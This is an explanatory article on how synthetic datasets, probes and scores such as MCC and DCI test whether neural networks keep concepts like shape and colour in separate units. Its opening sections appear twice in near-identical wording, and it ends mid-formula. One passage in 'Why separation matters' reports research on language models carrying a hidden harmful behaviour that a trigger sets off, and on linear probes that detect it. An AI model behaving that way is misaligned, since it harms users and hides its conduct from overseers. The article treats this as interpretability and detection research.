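# Testing whether neural networks learn separate, modular concept representations with synthetic datasets

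## What it means for a network to keep concepts separate

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it. This list is the layer's code (or representation) for the input, and each number in it is a unit, which many papers call a neuron. A concept is a property that varies across the data, such as the shape of an object, its colour or the tense of a verb. A network that learns to name coloured shapes must encode both shape and colour, but its designers do not choose which units encode each. Training may put shape in some units and colour in others, which makes the code disentangled. It may also spread both over the same units, which makes the code entangled, so an engineer who adjusts those units to change the colour also changes the shape.

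Researchers test for the difference with synthetic datasets. A program picks the concept values, builds an example from them and records those values. Researchers can then compare this ground truth with what the network's codes contain. Such a test covers only the concepts that somebody thought to write into the program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, defines a concept more broadly, as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", and allows for concepts that humans have no words for.

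### Directions, subspaces and probes

A code with two units is a point on a plane, with one axis for each unit, and a code with a thousand units is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Moving along a direction in that space can change several units at once, in fixed proportions. A subspace, such as a line or a plane, contains every point that can be reached by combining a given set of directions. Directions and subspaces can line up with single units, but they don't have to.

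The standard tool for finding a concept in a code is the linear probe. A researcher keeps the network fixed, collects its codes for many labelled inputs, and trains a classifier or regression to predict the concept from a weighted sum of the units. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that the classes a network was trained to distinguish became steadily easier to separate with a linear probe in deeper layers.

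### An example with two units

Suppose a program draws pictures of objects that vary in shape, s, and colour, c. Both are plain numbers here (say, how elongated the object is and how red), independent of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1. One network ends up with the clean code (s, c). Another ends up with a mixed code, whose units are

u₁ = s + 0.5c and u₂ = 0.5s + c.

The mixed code has lost nothing. Solving the two equations gives

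s = (4/3)u₁ − (2/3)u₂ and c = (4/3)u₂ − (2/3)u₁,

so a linear probe can recover both concepts exactly. An object with s = 1 and c = 2 has the mixed code (2, 2.5), and the formulas return 1 and 2.

Mixed units make it harder to change one concept without changing the other. Shape accounts for 80% of the variance of u₁ and colour for the other 20%, so an engineer might reasonably take u₁ for the shape unit. But raising u₁ by 1 raises s by 4/3 and also lowers c by 2/3. Likewise, raising u₂ by 1 raises c by 4/3 and lowers s by 2/3. To change shape alone, the engineer has to move both units together along the direction (1, 0.5), and to change colour alone, along (0.5, 1). The direction for changing shape is about 53 degrees from the probe's weights for shape, (4/3, −2/3), so a direction that works well for reading a concept can work poorly for changing it.

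This kind of mixing differs from a rotation. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) rotate a clean two-concept code by 45 degrees. Every unit then responds to both concepts, but the concepts' directions are still at right angles, and rotating the code back restores it. In the mixed code above, the directions for shape and colour are only about 37 degrees apart, so bringing them back to the two axes requires stretching the space as well as rotating it.

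How much the unit axes matter depends on the layer. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which gives individual units a special role. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation singles out the units in a transformer's residual stream (the running sum that passes between the layers of a language model), so there is little reason to expect a concept to correspond to a single unit there.

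The two-unit code has room for both concepts, but superposition is the hypothesis that a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has units. A space can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions, so some of the concepts' directions must overlap, and a reading of one concept picks up traces of others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), though they thought it "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks. How far superposition explains mixed units in large models remains in dispute.

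### Five claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that a network keeps shape and colour separate can mean any of the following.

1. A simple probe can read each concept from the code.
2. Each unit carries information about at most one concept.
3. Each concept occupies few units, ideally one.
4. A researcher can remove one concept and leave the others intact.
5. The network uses the concept to produce its output.

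In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) call a representation explicit if a simple probe can read concepts from it, modular if each unit encodes one concept, and compact if each concept is encoded by only a few units. Other authors call modularity "disentanglement" and compactness "completeness", according to the review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020).

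Explicitness is the weakest evidence of separation, since the clean and the mixed code pass it equally well. A failed linear probe is not conclusive either, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot use. Shi and colleagues describe a case where a single unit stores two on/off concepts as their difference, so +1 means only the first is on, −1 means only the second is on, and 0 usually means neither is. The best linear probe explains half the variance of each concept, however rare they are. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately is wrong only when both concepts are on, and if each is on 1% of the time, it explains about 99% of the variance.

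A representation can be modular or compact without being both. A unit that stores ten shapes and ten colours as a two-digit number, with 37 for shape 3 in colour 7, is as compact as possible but not modular. Ridgeway and Mozer illustrate the opposite case with an object's orientation, an angle θ. Two units holding sin θ and cos θ keep 359° close to 1°, whereas one unit holding θ puts them at opposite ends of its range. The two-unit code is modular and clearly better, though less compact. Ridgeway and Mozer conclude that compactness should not be part of the definition, and add that forcing a network into a minimal code can also make training get stuck. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018), by Higgins and colleagues, likewise lets a concept fill a subspace of several dimensions. This seems right to me for most purposes, because control depends mainly on whether concepts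 share space, and less on how much space each one takes up.

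## What it means for a network to keep concepts separate

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as an image or a sentence, through a series of layers to produce an output. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The list a layer computes is its code (or representation) for the input, and each number is a unit, which many papers call a neuron. A concept is a property that varies across the data, such as the shape of an object, its colour or the tense of a verb. A network that learns to name coloured shapes must encode both shape and colour, but its designers do not choose which units encode them. The code is disentangled if training puts shape in some units and colour in others, and entangled if training spreads both over the same units. An engineer who adjusts the units of an entangled code to change the colour also changes the shape.

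Researchers test for the difference with synthetic datasets. A program picks the concept values, records them and builds an example from them. Researchers can then compare these known values, called the ground truth, with what the network's codes contain. The test covers only the concepts that someone thought to write into the program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, defines a concept more broadly, as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge", and allows for concepts that humans have no words for.

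### Directions, subspaces and probes

A code with two units is a point on a plane, with one axis for each unit, and a code with a thousand units is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Moving in one direction in that space means changing units together in fixed proportions. A subspace, such as a line or a plane, is everything one can reach by combining a set of directions. Directions and subspaces may or may not line up with single units.

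The standard tool for finding a concept in a code is the linear probe, a classifier or regression that predicts the concept from a weighted sum of the units. A researcher trains the probe on the network's codes for many labelled inputs, leaving the network itself unchanged. Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) and found that probes separated the classes more easily the deeper the layer.

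### An example with two units

Suppose a program draws pictures of objects that vary in shape, s, and colour, c. Both are plain numbers here (say, how elongated the object is and how red), independent of each other, with mean 0 and variance 1. One network ends up with the clean code (s, c). Another ends up with a mixed code, whose units are

u₁ = s + 0.5c and u₂ = 0.5s + c.

The mixed code has lost nothing. Solving the two equations gives

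s = (4/3)u₁ − (2/3)u₂ and c = (4/3)u₂ − (2/3)u₁,

so a linear probe can recover both concepts exactly. An object with s = 1 and c = 2 has the mixed code (2, 2.5), and the formulas return 1 and 2.

Raising u₁ alone by 1 raises s by 4/3 but also lowers c by 2/3, even though an engineer might reasonably take u₁ for the shape unit because shape accounts for 80% of its variance and colour for the other 20%. Likewise, raising u₂ alone by 1 raises c by 4/3 and lowers s by 2/3. To change only shape, the engineer has to move both units along the direction (1, 0.5), and to change only colour, along (0.5, 1). The probe's weights for shape, (4/3, −2/3), point about 53 degrees away from (1, 0.5), so moving the units along the direction used to read shape would also change colour.

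Mixing of this kind differs from rotation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, rotate a clean two-concept code by 45 degrees. Every unit then responds to both concepts, but the concepts' directions are still at right angles, and reversing the rotation restores the original code. In the mixed code above, the directions for shape and colour are only about 37 degrees apart, so bringing them back to the two axes requires stretching the space as well as rotating it.

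How much the unit axes matter depends on the layer. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which gives individual units a special role. Barez and colleagues point out that no operation singles out the units in a transformer's residual stream (the running sum that passes between the layers of a language model), so a concept may lie along any direction there.

The two-unit code has room for both concepts. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts in a layer than the layer has units. A space can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions, so some of the concepts' directions must overlap, and a reading of one concept picks up traces of others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this effect in small artificial networks, but how far it explains mixed units in large models is still disputed.

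### Five claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that a network keeps shape and colour separate can mean any of the following.

1. A simple probe can read each concept from the code.
2. Each unit carries information about at most one concept.
3. Each concept occupies few units, ideally one.
4. A researcher can remove one concept and leave the others intact.
5. The network uses the concept to produce its output.

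In *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) use "modularity" to mean that each unit encodes one concept, "compactness" to mean that only a few units encode each concept, and "explicitness" to mean that a simple probe can read the concepts. Other authors call modularity "disentanglement" and compactness "completeness," as the review *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) notes.

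Explicitness is weak evidence of separation because the clean and mixed codes score equally well on it. A failed linear probe is not conclusive either. Shi and colleagues describe a single unit that stores the difference between two on/off concepts. Its value is +1 if only the first is on, −1 if only the second is on, and 0 if neither or both are on. The best linear probe explains half the variance of each concept, however rare the concepts are. A decoder that treats positive and negative values separately is wrong only when both concepts are on, so if each is on 1% of the time, it explains about 99% of the variance.

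A representation can have either modularity or compactness without the other. A unit that stores ten shapes and ten colours as a two-digit number, with 37 for shape 3 in colour 7, is as compact as possible but not modular at all. Ridgeway and Mozer illustrate the opposite case with an object's orientation, an angle θ. Two units holding sin θ and cos θ keep 359° close to 1°, whereas one unit holding θ puts them at opposite ends of its range, so the two-unit code is better despite being less compact. They conclude that compactness should not be part of the definition, and add that forcing a network into a minimal code can also trap its training in a poor solution. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins et al., 2018) likewise allows a concept to occupy a subspace of several dimensions. This looks right for most purposes, because an engineer who wants to adjust the orientation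 cares whether those two units also encode colour, but hardly cares how many units there are.

Whether a researcher can remove one concept without affecting another depends on what they delete. In the mixed code, fixing u₁ at its average of 0 leaves only u₂, from which a probe can still explain 20% of the variance in shape but only 80% of the variance in colour. The researcher could instead delete the direction (1, 0.5) by projecting each pair (u₁, u₂) onto the line perpendicular to it. Position along that line is proportional to −u₁ + 2u₂, which equals 1.5c. This removes shape entirely and keeps all the information about colour, even though neither unit is modular.

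Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that a lack of specialised single neurons does not show that a network's computation lacks modules. They borrow their standard from neuroscience, where the best evidence for two modules is a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs one function and spares another, and damage elsewhere does the reverse. By this standard, a network that shows a double dissociation has functional modularity, whether or not its single neurons are specialised.

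A network can keep a concept separate without using it. If the output attached to the clean code reports only c, shape still has its own unit, a probe reads it perfectly and a researcher can delete it without affecting colour, but the network never uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) cites evidence of this in real networks, from work by Ravichander and others in which probes succeeded on linguistic properties that the network's task had not required. To show that a network uses a concept, researchers have to intervene on the code and watch the output. The results so far are mixed. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews one study, of subject-verb agreement, in which researchers concluded that probes can identify what a model uses, and another, on properties such as parts of speech, in which researchers concluded that they do not always do so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic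 Interpretability* (2025) accordingly recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses.

### Two roots

The claims about readability, modularity and compactness come from disentangled representation learning, a branch of machine learning. It assumes, as Ridgeway and Mozer put it, that a set of underlying factors generates the observations, and it aims to recover those factors in a code. Pictures of animals, for instance, might come from a few factors such as body size, ear length, and feet or fins, which can be combined to produce many different animals. Each pixel depends on several factors at once, so the network has to separate them. Most work in this field trains a new network to produce a code with these properties. Researchers later began applying the field's measures to networks trained for other purposes.

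The interest in removal and use comes from older work in philosophy. Jerry Fodor held that thoughts have parts, and that the same parts recur in different thoughts. In 1988 he and Zenon Pylyshyn gave the example of inferring that turtles are slower than Ferraris from the premises that turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "rabbits" is the same constituent in both premises, not just a similar one. A constituent must also be separable from its context, so that "John" can appear in both "John loves Mary" and "Joe loves John". In 1998 Fodor added, among other conditions, that concepts act as mental causes and effects.

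Fodor and Pylyshyn, who criticized neural networks as models of the mind, granted that a network could implement a system of this kind. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) observes that Fodor and Pylyshyn did not explain how anyone would know that it had. Lovering and Pavlick turned some of Fodor's conditions into tests on synthetic images. They chose synthetic data because it let them guarantee that the images contained the structure Fodor described, which nobody can guarantee for photographs.

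### Why separation matters

The practical motive is interpretability, the effort to understand what networks compute internally. The most modest use is reading a network, which for some purposes requires only the first of the five claims, that a probe can find the concept. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and others on models with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. Simple linear probes identified the triggered inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Such an alarm can be useful even if nobody knows how the behaviour arises. But in the mixed code, an alarm that relied on u₁ to detect shape would also go off for some changes of colour.

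Editing a concept in a network requires more separation than detecting it. Engineers can steer a language model by adding a direction to its internal activations as it runs, for example to make it refuse more or fewer requests. If that direction overlaps with those for other concepts, the edit has side effects that may well go unnoticed. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the features they extracted from language models mostly tracked one concept each, yet steering the feature for one concept often shifted several. In their view, steering can be trusted only to the extent that concepts are independent. If an edit also changes concepts that happened not to matter in the text used to test it, engineers can't predict its effect on other kinds of text from that test.

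### Why natural data cannot settle the matter alone

Photographs and web text do not come with a list of the concepts behind them. People can label some, but the labels contain mistakes and omit concepts the labellers did not think of. Shi and colleagues note that researchers studying networks trained on such data rely mostly on indirect measures of whether they have found the right features.

Correlation is the deeper problem, because perfect labels would not remove it. Suppose that elongated objects tend to be red, with a correlation of 0.8 between s and c. The first unit of the clean code is still exactly s, but a probe can explain 64% of the variance in colour from that unit alone, so the clean code looks mixed. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) raises the same objection to the usual definition of modularity, which a unit identical to one factor violates whenever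 that factor shares information with another.

Probing can also produce the opposite error, detecting a concept that is absent. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested probes on representations that did not contain the concept in question. When the concept was uncorrelated with the network's main task, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. Accuracy rose as the correlation increased, because the probe could predict the concept from the main-task feature.

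If two concepts always occur together, no method can tell them apart without further assumptions. According to Mueller and colleagues, even a couple of examples in which the concepts differ can be enough in theory, so natural data may still be usable. With a program, researchers can generate as many such examples as they want and set the correlation between the concepts to zero or any other value. Strictly speaking, though, the results hold only for the world the program describes.

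## How the synthetic datasets are built

A designer can build known concepts into pictures or sentences, into the representations a network would compute from them, or into the network itself. Pictures are the most common choice, and dSprites is the standard example.

### dSprites, step by step

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released dSprites as a "unit test" for networks that learn without labels. Each picture is 64 × 64 pixels and shows one white shape on black. A program draws 3 shapes (square, ellipse and heart) at 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. It draws every combination exactly once, without noise, which makes 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 pictures. Colour formally counts as a sixth factor in the dataset, but it is always white.

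This grid makes the factors independent by construction. Hearts make up a third of all the pictures and a third of those at any given size, orientation and position, so the other factors carry no information about shape. The correlation between any two factors is exactly zero.

The pictures also come in a fixed order, with vertical position changing fastest and shape slowest. If the values of each factor are numbered from 0, a picture's place in the file is

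(((shape × 6 + size) × 40 + orientation) × 32 + x) × 32 + y.

Picture 625,157 shows a heart (shape 2) of size 3 and orientation 10, at x = 16 and y = 5. Adding 1,024 to the picture number gives the same heart turned by one step.

### Larger image sets

Burgess and Kim (2018) built Shapes3D, which shows a coloured object in a coloured room. MPI3D, from *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019), shows a robot arm holding an object. Its three versions use simple simulated images, realistic simulated images and photographs of a real arm. *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning* (2020) introduced Isaac3D, which shows a robot arm in a simulated kitchen. All three datasets contain every combination of their factors. CausalVerse, by Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), contains 24 simulated scenes, from falling balls to city traffic.

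| Dataset | Factors (number of values) | Size | Resolution in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape (3), size (6), orientation (40), horizontal and vertical position (32 each) | 737,280 images | 64 × 64 |
| Shapes3D | floor, wall and object hue (10 each), size (8), shape (4), orientation (15) | 480,000 images | 64 × 64 |
| MPI3D | object colour (6), shape (6), size (2), camera height (3), background colour (3), two arm joints (40 each) | 1,036,800 images per version | 64 × 64 to 512 × 512 |
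| Isaac3D | object shape (3), size (4) and colour (4), wall colour (4), camera height (4), light intensity (4) and direction (6), arm movement (8 horizontal, 5 vertical) | 737,280 images | 512 × 512 |
| CausalVerse | 3 to more than 100 variables, depending on the scene | about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos | mostly 1024 × 1024 or 1920 × 1080 |

A full grid quickly becomes too large as factors are added. Isaac3D, with nine factors, is the same size as dSprites only because no factor takes more than eight values. The human figures in CausalVerse have 19 variables, so a full grid with just three values for each would need more than a billion images. Chen and colleagues therefore sample the variables according to a causal graph that specifies which variables influence which others. For instance, a figure's gender affects its clothing, and cars in the traffic scenes stop at red lights. Some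 of the graphs follow physical laws, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that those for the human figures are arbitrary.

Users can also change the generator to suit the method they are testing. One method in the CausalVerse study needs examples from many settings, but the standard scenes offered only four. Chen and colleagues generated 40,040 new images with enough settings, and the method then recovered the variables better. Without the new images, they could not have told whether the method was poor or the data unsuitable.

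### Sentences and codes

For text, the program is usually a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences, with a probability for each choice. If the program picks the past tense and the passive voice, the rules might produce "The soup was cooked by the chef", and the program stores both choices as labels. Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 training sentences this way, labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area.

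A designer can know which concepts are in an input without knowing how a network encodes them. To test a tool for reading codes, the designer can therefore generate the codes directly. For example, they can generate the mixed code for shape and colour using only random values of s and c. They then know the true direction of each concept and can check whether the tool finds it.

### Networks with a planted algorithm

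Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without any training. Their main example computes, at each position in a string, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the string "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. One layer sets a variable to 1 wherever the letter is x and to 0 elsewhere. A later layer averages that variable over all positions up to the current one. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 for the input and one for each of the two computed variables. Tracr gives every variable its own subspace, at right angles to the rest, so the representation is disentangled by construction.

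Unlike ordinarily trained networks, Tracr's networks have mostly zero weights and activations and no concepts in superposition, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing them. The letter-counting network still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but it seemed to store each item's target position as a single number, while the original used a separate dimension for each possible position. The program therefore no longer described exactly how the network worked.

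Gupta and colleagues instead train a network to follow a known algorithm. For example, the algorithm might add three numbers, a + b + c, by computing a + b first. If it runs on (1, 2, 3) but its intermediate sum is replaced with the one from a run on (2, 5, 4), it outputs 7 + 3 = 10. Training pushes the network to output 10 as well when the same swap is made in the component assigned to a + b. Training also penalises the network for wrong answers when nothing is swapped, and for changes in its output when the swap is in a component with no assigned role. InterpBench contains 86 small transformers trained this way.

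The 16 main networks passed all the swap tests on validation data. But when Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of swapping them, some components with no assigned role affected the output. They acknowledge that the planted algorithms may not describe the networks entirely accurately, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Training can also fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports an attempt to add 30 more programs. In 21 cases the trained network did not reproduce the program's behaviour on new inputs, and one program took too long to compile, which left 8.

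Researchers can use planted algorithms to test explanations of what a network's components do, as well as claims about where an algorithm is located. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses the source programs to label the roles of 163 components in 84 networks, so that explanations can be checked against the labels. But each InterpBench network performs only one task, and Gupta and colleagues think each has too few concepts to show superposition. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) trained several algorithms through the same layer, hoping to produce neurons that respond to more than one concept, but they ran out of time to check whether any did.

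### Independent or correlated factors

Independent factors are the easy case, because the data contain no correlations that could lead a network to merge them, but they are also unrealistic. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of body height and foot length, which are correlated in real people. A dataset built like dSprites would contain as many tall people with small feet as tall people with large feet.

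The simplest way to add a correlation is oversampling, or repeating some examples in the training data. For example, a designer could start with 100 pictures of each combination of two shapes (elongated and round) and two colours (red and blue), then include each red elongated and blue round picture four times.

| | Elongated | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 → 400 | 100 → 100 |
| Blue | 100 → 100 | 100 → 400 |

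The correlation in such a table is the product of the two matching counts minus the product of the other two, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Before oversampling it is 0. Afterwards it is

(400 × 400 − 100 × 100) / (500 × 500) = 0.6.

With k copies of each matching picture (both red and elongated, or neither), the correlation between red and elongated is (k − 1)/(k + 1), so a correlation of 0.8 requires nine copies. Half the pictures are still red and half are still elongated. If the designer copied only the red elongated pictures, red would become more common overall, and the correlation could never exceed 0.5.

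To correlate two factors with many values, Träuble and colleagues rescaled both to run from 0 to 1 and drew each pair of values with a probability proportional to exp(−(c₁ − c₂)²/2σ²). A smaller σ keeps the two values closer together, so the correlation is stronger. They used σ values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, which for finely graded factors give correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.15. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a test with σ = 0.1 as having "0.1 correlation", but by this formula the correlation is above 0.9.

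Designers can also start with more examples than they need and discard some. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) draws three to six times as many examples as it needs and resamples them to match the intended correlation. *DisUnknown* (2021) uses a subset of Shapes3D in which floor hue and wall hue have mutual information of ln 10 − ln 3, the same as if each floor hue occurred with only three of the ten wall hues, equally often.

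When colour predicts shape in the data, even a representation that separates the two looks mixed. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) finds that no network can encode correlated factors in statistically independent subspaces, even with a full set of labels. Training the network on one correlation and testing it on another is fairer than checking for independence. If the network uses colour to predict shape, its errors should increase.

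### Combinations held out of training

Oversampling leaves some blue elongated objects in the training data. A designer can instead withhold a combination entirely and use it only for testing. Withholding every dSprites image with a heart in the right half would remove 6 × 40 × 16 × 32 = 122,880 images, a sixth of the set. The network would still see hearts on the left, and squares and ellipses on the right. A random split is a much weaker test because almost every test image has a nearly identical one in the training data.

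Withholding a combination also introduces a correlation. If the designer removes the blue elongated pictures from the original table, leaving 100 pictures in each of the other three cells, the correlation rises from 0 to 0.5. A network that fails on the missing combination may have learned that correlation. Success on the missing combination doesn't prove that the network keeps the factors separate, either. Träuble and colleagues found that networks that had mixed two correlated factors could still handle combinations missing from their training data, though they judged this by eye.

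### Nuisance variation and minimal pairs

Some datasets add nuisance variation, which a network should ignore. Noisy-dSprites puts the shapes on a noisy background, and Scream-dSprites puts them on random patches of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. These versions test whether a representation that works on a black background still works on a distracting one. Researchers decide what counts as a nuisance. Color-dSprites gives the shapes random colours, which can be treated as a distraction or recorded as another factor, as *Transferring disentangled representations* (Dapueto, Noceti and Odone, 2024) does.

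A minimal pair is two examples that differ in only one concept, such as pictures 625,157 and 626,181 of dSprites, which differ only in orientation. Each dSprites picture forms a minimal pair with 108 others. Dapueto and colleagues use minimal pairs to find where a network encodes a factor. Across many pairs that differ only in orientation, the units that encode orientation should change and the others should stay nearly the same. This is more direct than looking for correlations across the whole dataset, where a unit may correlate with orientation only because it responds to something related.

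Minimal pairs are harder to make when concepts depend on each other. In one CausalVerse scene, a cylinder compresses a spring. A heavier cylinder compresses the same spring further, so no two pictures can differ in the cylinder's mass alone. The problem is milder in sentences. Changing "The chef cooks the soup" to the past tense alters one word, but changing it to the passive reorders the sentence and makes it longer. A unit that responds to the change to passive might encode sentence length rather than voice.

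### What the factor list takes for granted

The designer decides what counts as one concept by choosing which factors to list. dSprites records position as horizontal and vertical, but a network could encode position along the two diagonals without losing information. Each of those units would then mix two of the listed factors. Similarly, a unit that tracks the top edge of the shape would seem to mix vertical position with size, even though the top edge is a sensible concept, and a more useful one for a robot that has to fit the object under a shelf.

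The list also assumes that each factor is visible in the picture. In MPI3D, the objects are mounted so that no axis of symmetry lines up with a joint of the arm, because otherwise the arm could turn an object without visibly changing it. In dSprites, however, a square turned by about 90 degrees looks almost the same as before, so a network that gets its orientation wrong may not have enough information to determine it.

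A test of this kind misses any concept left off the list, and it cannot show that a network trained on photographs would organise the listed concepts in the same way. Lindner and colleagues regard success on their compiled networks as a "minimum bar" for an interpretability tool. Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool which fails on networks as simple as theirs will not work on large language models either. That claim seems too strong, because they also noticed that the gradients in their networks are unusually small, possibly because of the training. This may explain why some tools that rely on gradients did badly, and those tools might do better on an ordinary network.

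## How separation is scored

When a dataset records its true factors, researchers can compare them with a network's codes and summarize the comparison as a score, usually between 0 and 1. The review *Measuring Disentanglement* sorts these scores into three families. For the first, researchers hold one factor fixed, or vary only one, and observe how the units respond. For the second, they train a predictor to read the factors from the code. For the third, they estimate mutual information, the number of bits that a unit reveals about a factor. The mean correlation coefficient requires none of these steps and is the easiest score to calculate by hand.

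The test cases are the clean code (s, c) and the mixed code, with units u₁ = s + 0.5c and u₂ = 0.5s + c. As before, shape s and colour c are independent, with variance 1. In the general formulas, the data have K factors, v₁ to v_K, and the code has L units, u₁ to u_L.

### Matching each factor to a unit

To find the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a researcher computes the correlation between every factor and every unit, ignoring signs. The next step is to pair each factor with a different unit so that the correlations of the pairs add up to as much as possible. The MCC is their average:

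MCC = (1/K) × max over pairings π of Σⱼ |corr(vⱼ, u_π(j))|

The clean code scores 1. In the mixed code, u₁ has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its correlation is 1/√1.25 = 0.89 with shape and 0.5/√1.25 = 0.45 with colour. For u₂, the two correlations are swapped. Pairing shape with u₁ and colour with u₂ gives an average of 0.89, and the opposite pairing gives 0.45, so the MCC is 0.89. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) derives the general formula: if each unit contains its own factor plus ε times the other, and the factors are independent, each unit's correlation with its own factor is 1/√(1 + ε²).

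An MCC of 1 means that each factor has a unit that encodes only that factor. The score therefore covers both modularity and compactness, though it ignores any units left over after the pairing. It also depends on the type of correlation. If a factor s is normally distributed, a unit that encodes it as s³ has a Pearson correlation of only 0.77 with s, but a Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, of 1.

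Mueller and colleagues use a looser version that matches each concept to the unit that correlates with it best, so two concepts can share a unit. Suppose one unit holds s + c and the other holds noise. The looser version gives 0.71, because both concepts match the first unit, while one-to-one matching gives 0.35. For concepts with several values, such as positive, neutral and negative sentiment, Mueller and colleagues turn each value into a yes-or-no variable and average the correlations.

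### Training a predictor

To measure explicitness, a researcher fits a linear regression that predicts each factor from the whole code, then averages R², the share of variance explained, across factors. Both codes score 1 because a linear probe recovers both factors exactly from either code. For categorical factors, Ridgeway and Mozer train a logistic regression to tell each value from the rest and average the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing.

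For each factor, the SAP score (separated attribute predictability) takes the R² of the best single unit and subtracts that of the second best. It then averages these differences over factors. In the mixed code, u₁ explains 80% of the variance in shape and u₂ explains 20%, so SAP is 0.6. SAP measures compactness, since the difference falls to zero when the two best units encode the same factor equally well.

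Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI in 2018. It provides separate scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which correspond to modularity, compactness and explicitness. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the calculation as follows.

1. Train a probe to predict each factor from all the units. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of unit i for factor j, scaled so that the importances for each factor add up to 1. For a linear probe with weights wᵢⱼ, this is Rᵢⱼ = |wᵢⱼ| / Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ|.
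2. For each unit, work out how its importance divides among the factors: Pᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / Σₖ Rᵢₖ.
3. Compute the unit's disentanglement, Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ. This is 1 minus the entropy of the division.
4. Average over units, giving more weight to the important ones: D = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ, where ρᵢ = (1/K) Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ.
5. For completeness, work out how each factor divides among the units: Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ. Then average over factors.
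6. For informativeness, subtract the probe's prediction error from 1 and average over factors.

In the mixed code, the probe for shape has weights 4/3 and −2/3, so u₁ gets two thirds of the importance and u₂ one third.

| Importance | Shape | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The disentanglement of u₁ is

D₁ = 1 + (2/3) log₂(2/3) + (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 1 − 0.918 = 0.08.

The other unit scores the same, and so does completeness. The clean code gets 1 on both.

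The scores run from 0 to 1 only if the base of the logarithm equals the number of alternatives. The base is K for disentanglement, because a unit's importance can be spread over K factors, and L for completeness, because a factor can be spread over L units. With natural logarithms, the mixed code would score 0.36 instead of 0.08, and a unit divided equally between shape and colour would score 0.31 instead of 0. With more than two factors, the lowest possible score would be negative. Mueller and colleagues show no base in their formulas. They have four concepts, so natural logarithms would give a unit equally important for all four a score of 1 − ln 4 = −0.39. They describe such a unit as scoring near 0, which implies base 4.

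The score also depends on how importance is defined. Squaring the weights, for example, would change the division to 4/5 and 1/5 and raise disentanglement to 0.28. Eastwood and Williams used either a lasso regression (a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero) or a random forest, which has its own measure of importance. Eastwood and colleagues extended the calculation to other probes with SAGE, a method that estimates how much each unit contributes to prediction accuracy.

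They also add two scores, which makes DCI into DCI-ES. Size, S, is K/L. Explicitness, E, captures how powerful a probe has to be to get the information out. A researcher trains probes of increasing capacity, such as deeper and deeper trees, and plots their error against capacity. If A is the area between that curve and its lowest level, then

E = 1 − A / [½ (κ_max − κ_min)(ℓ_base − ℓ_best)],

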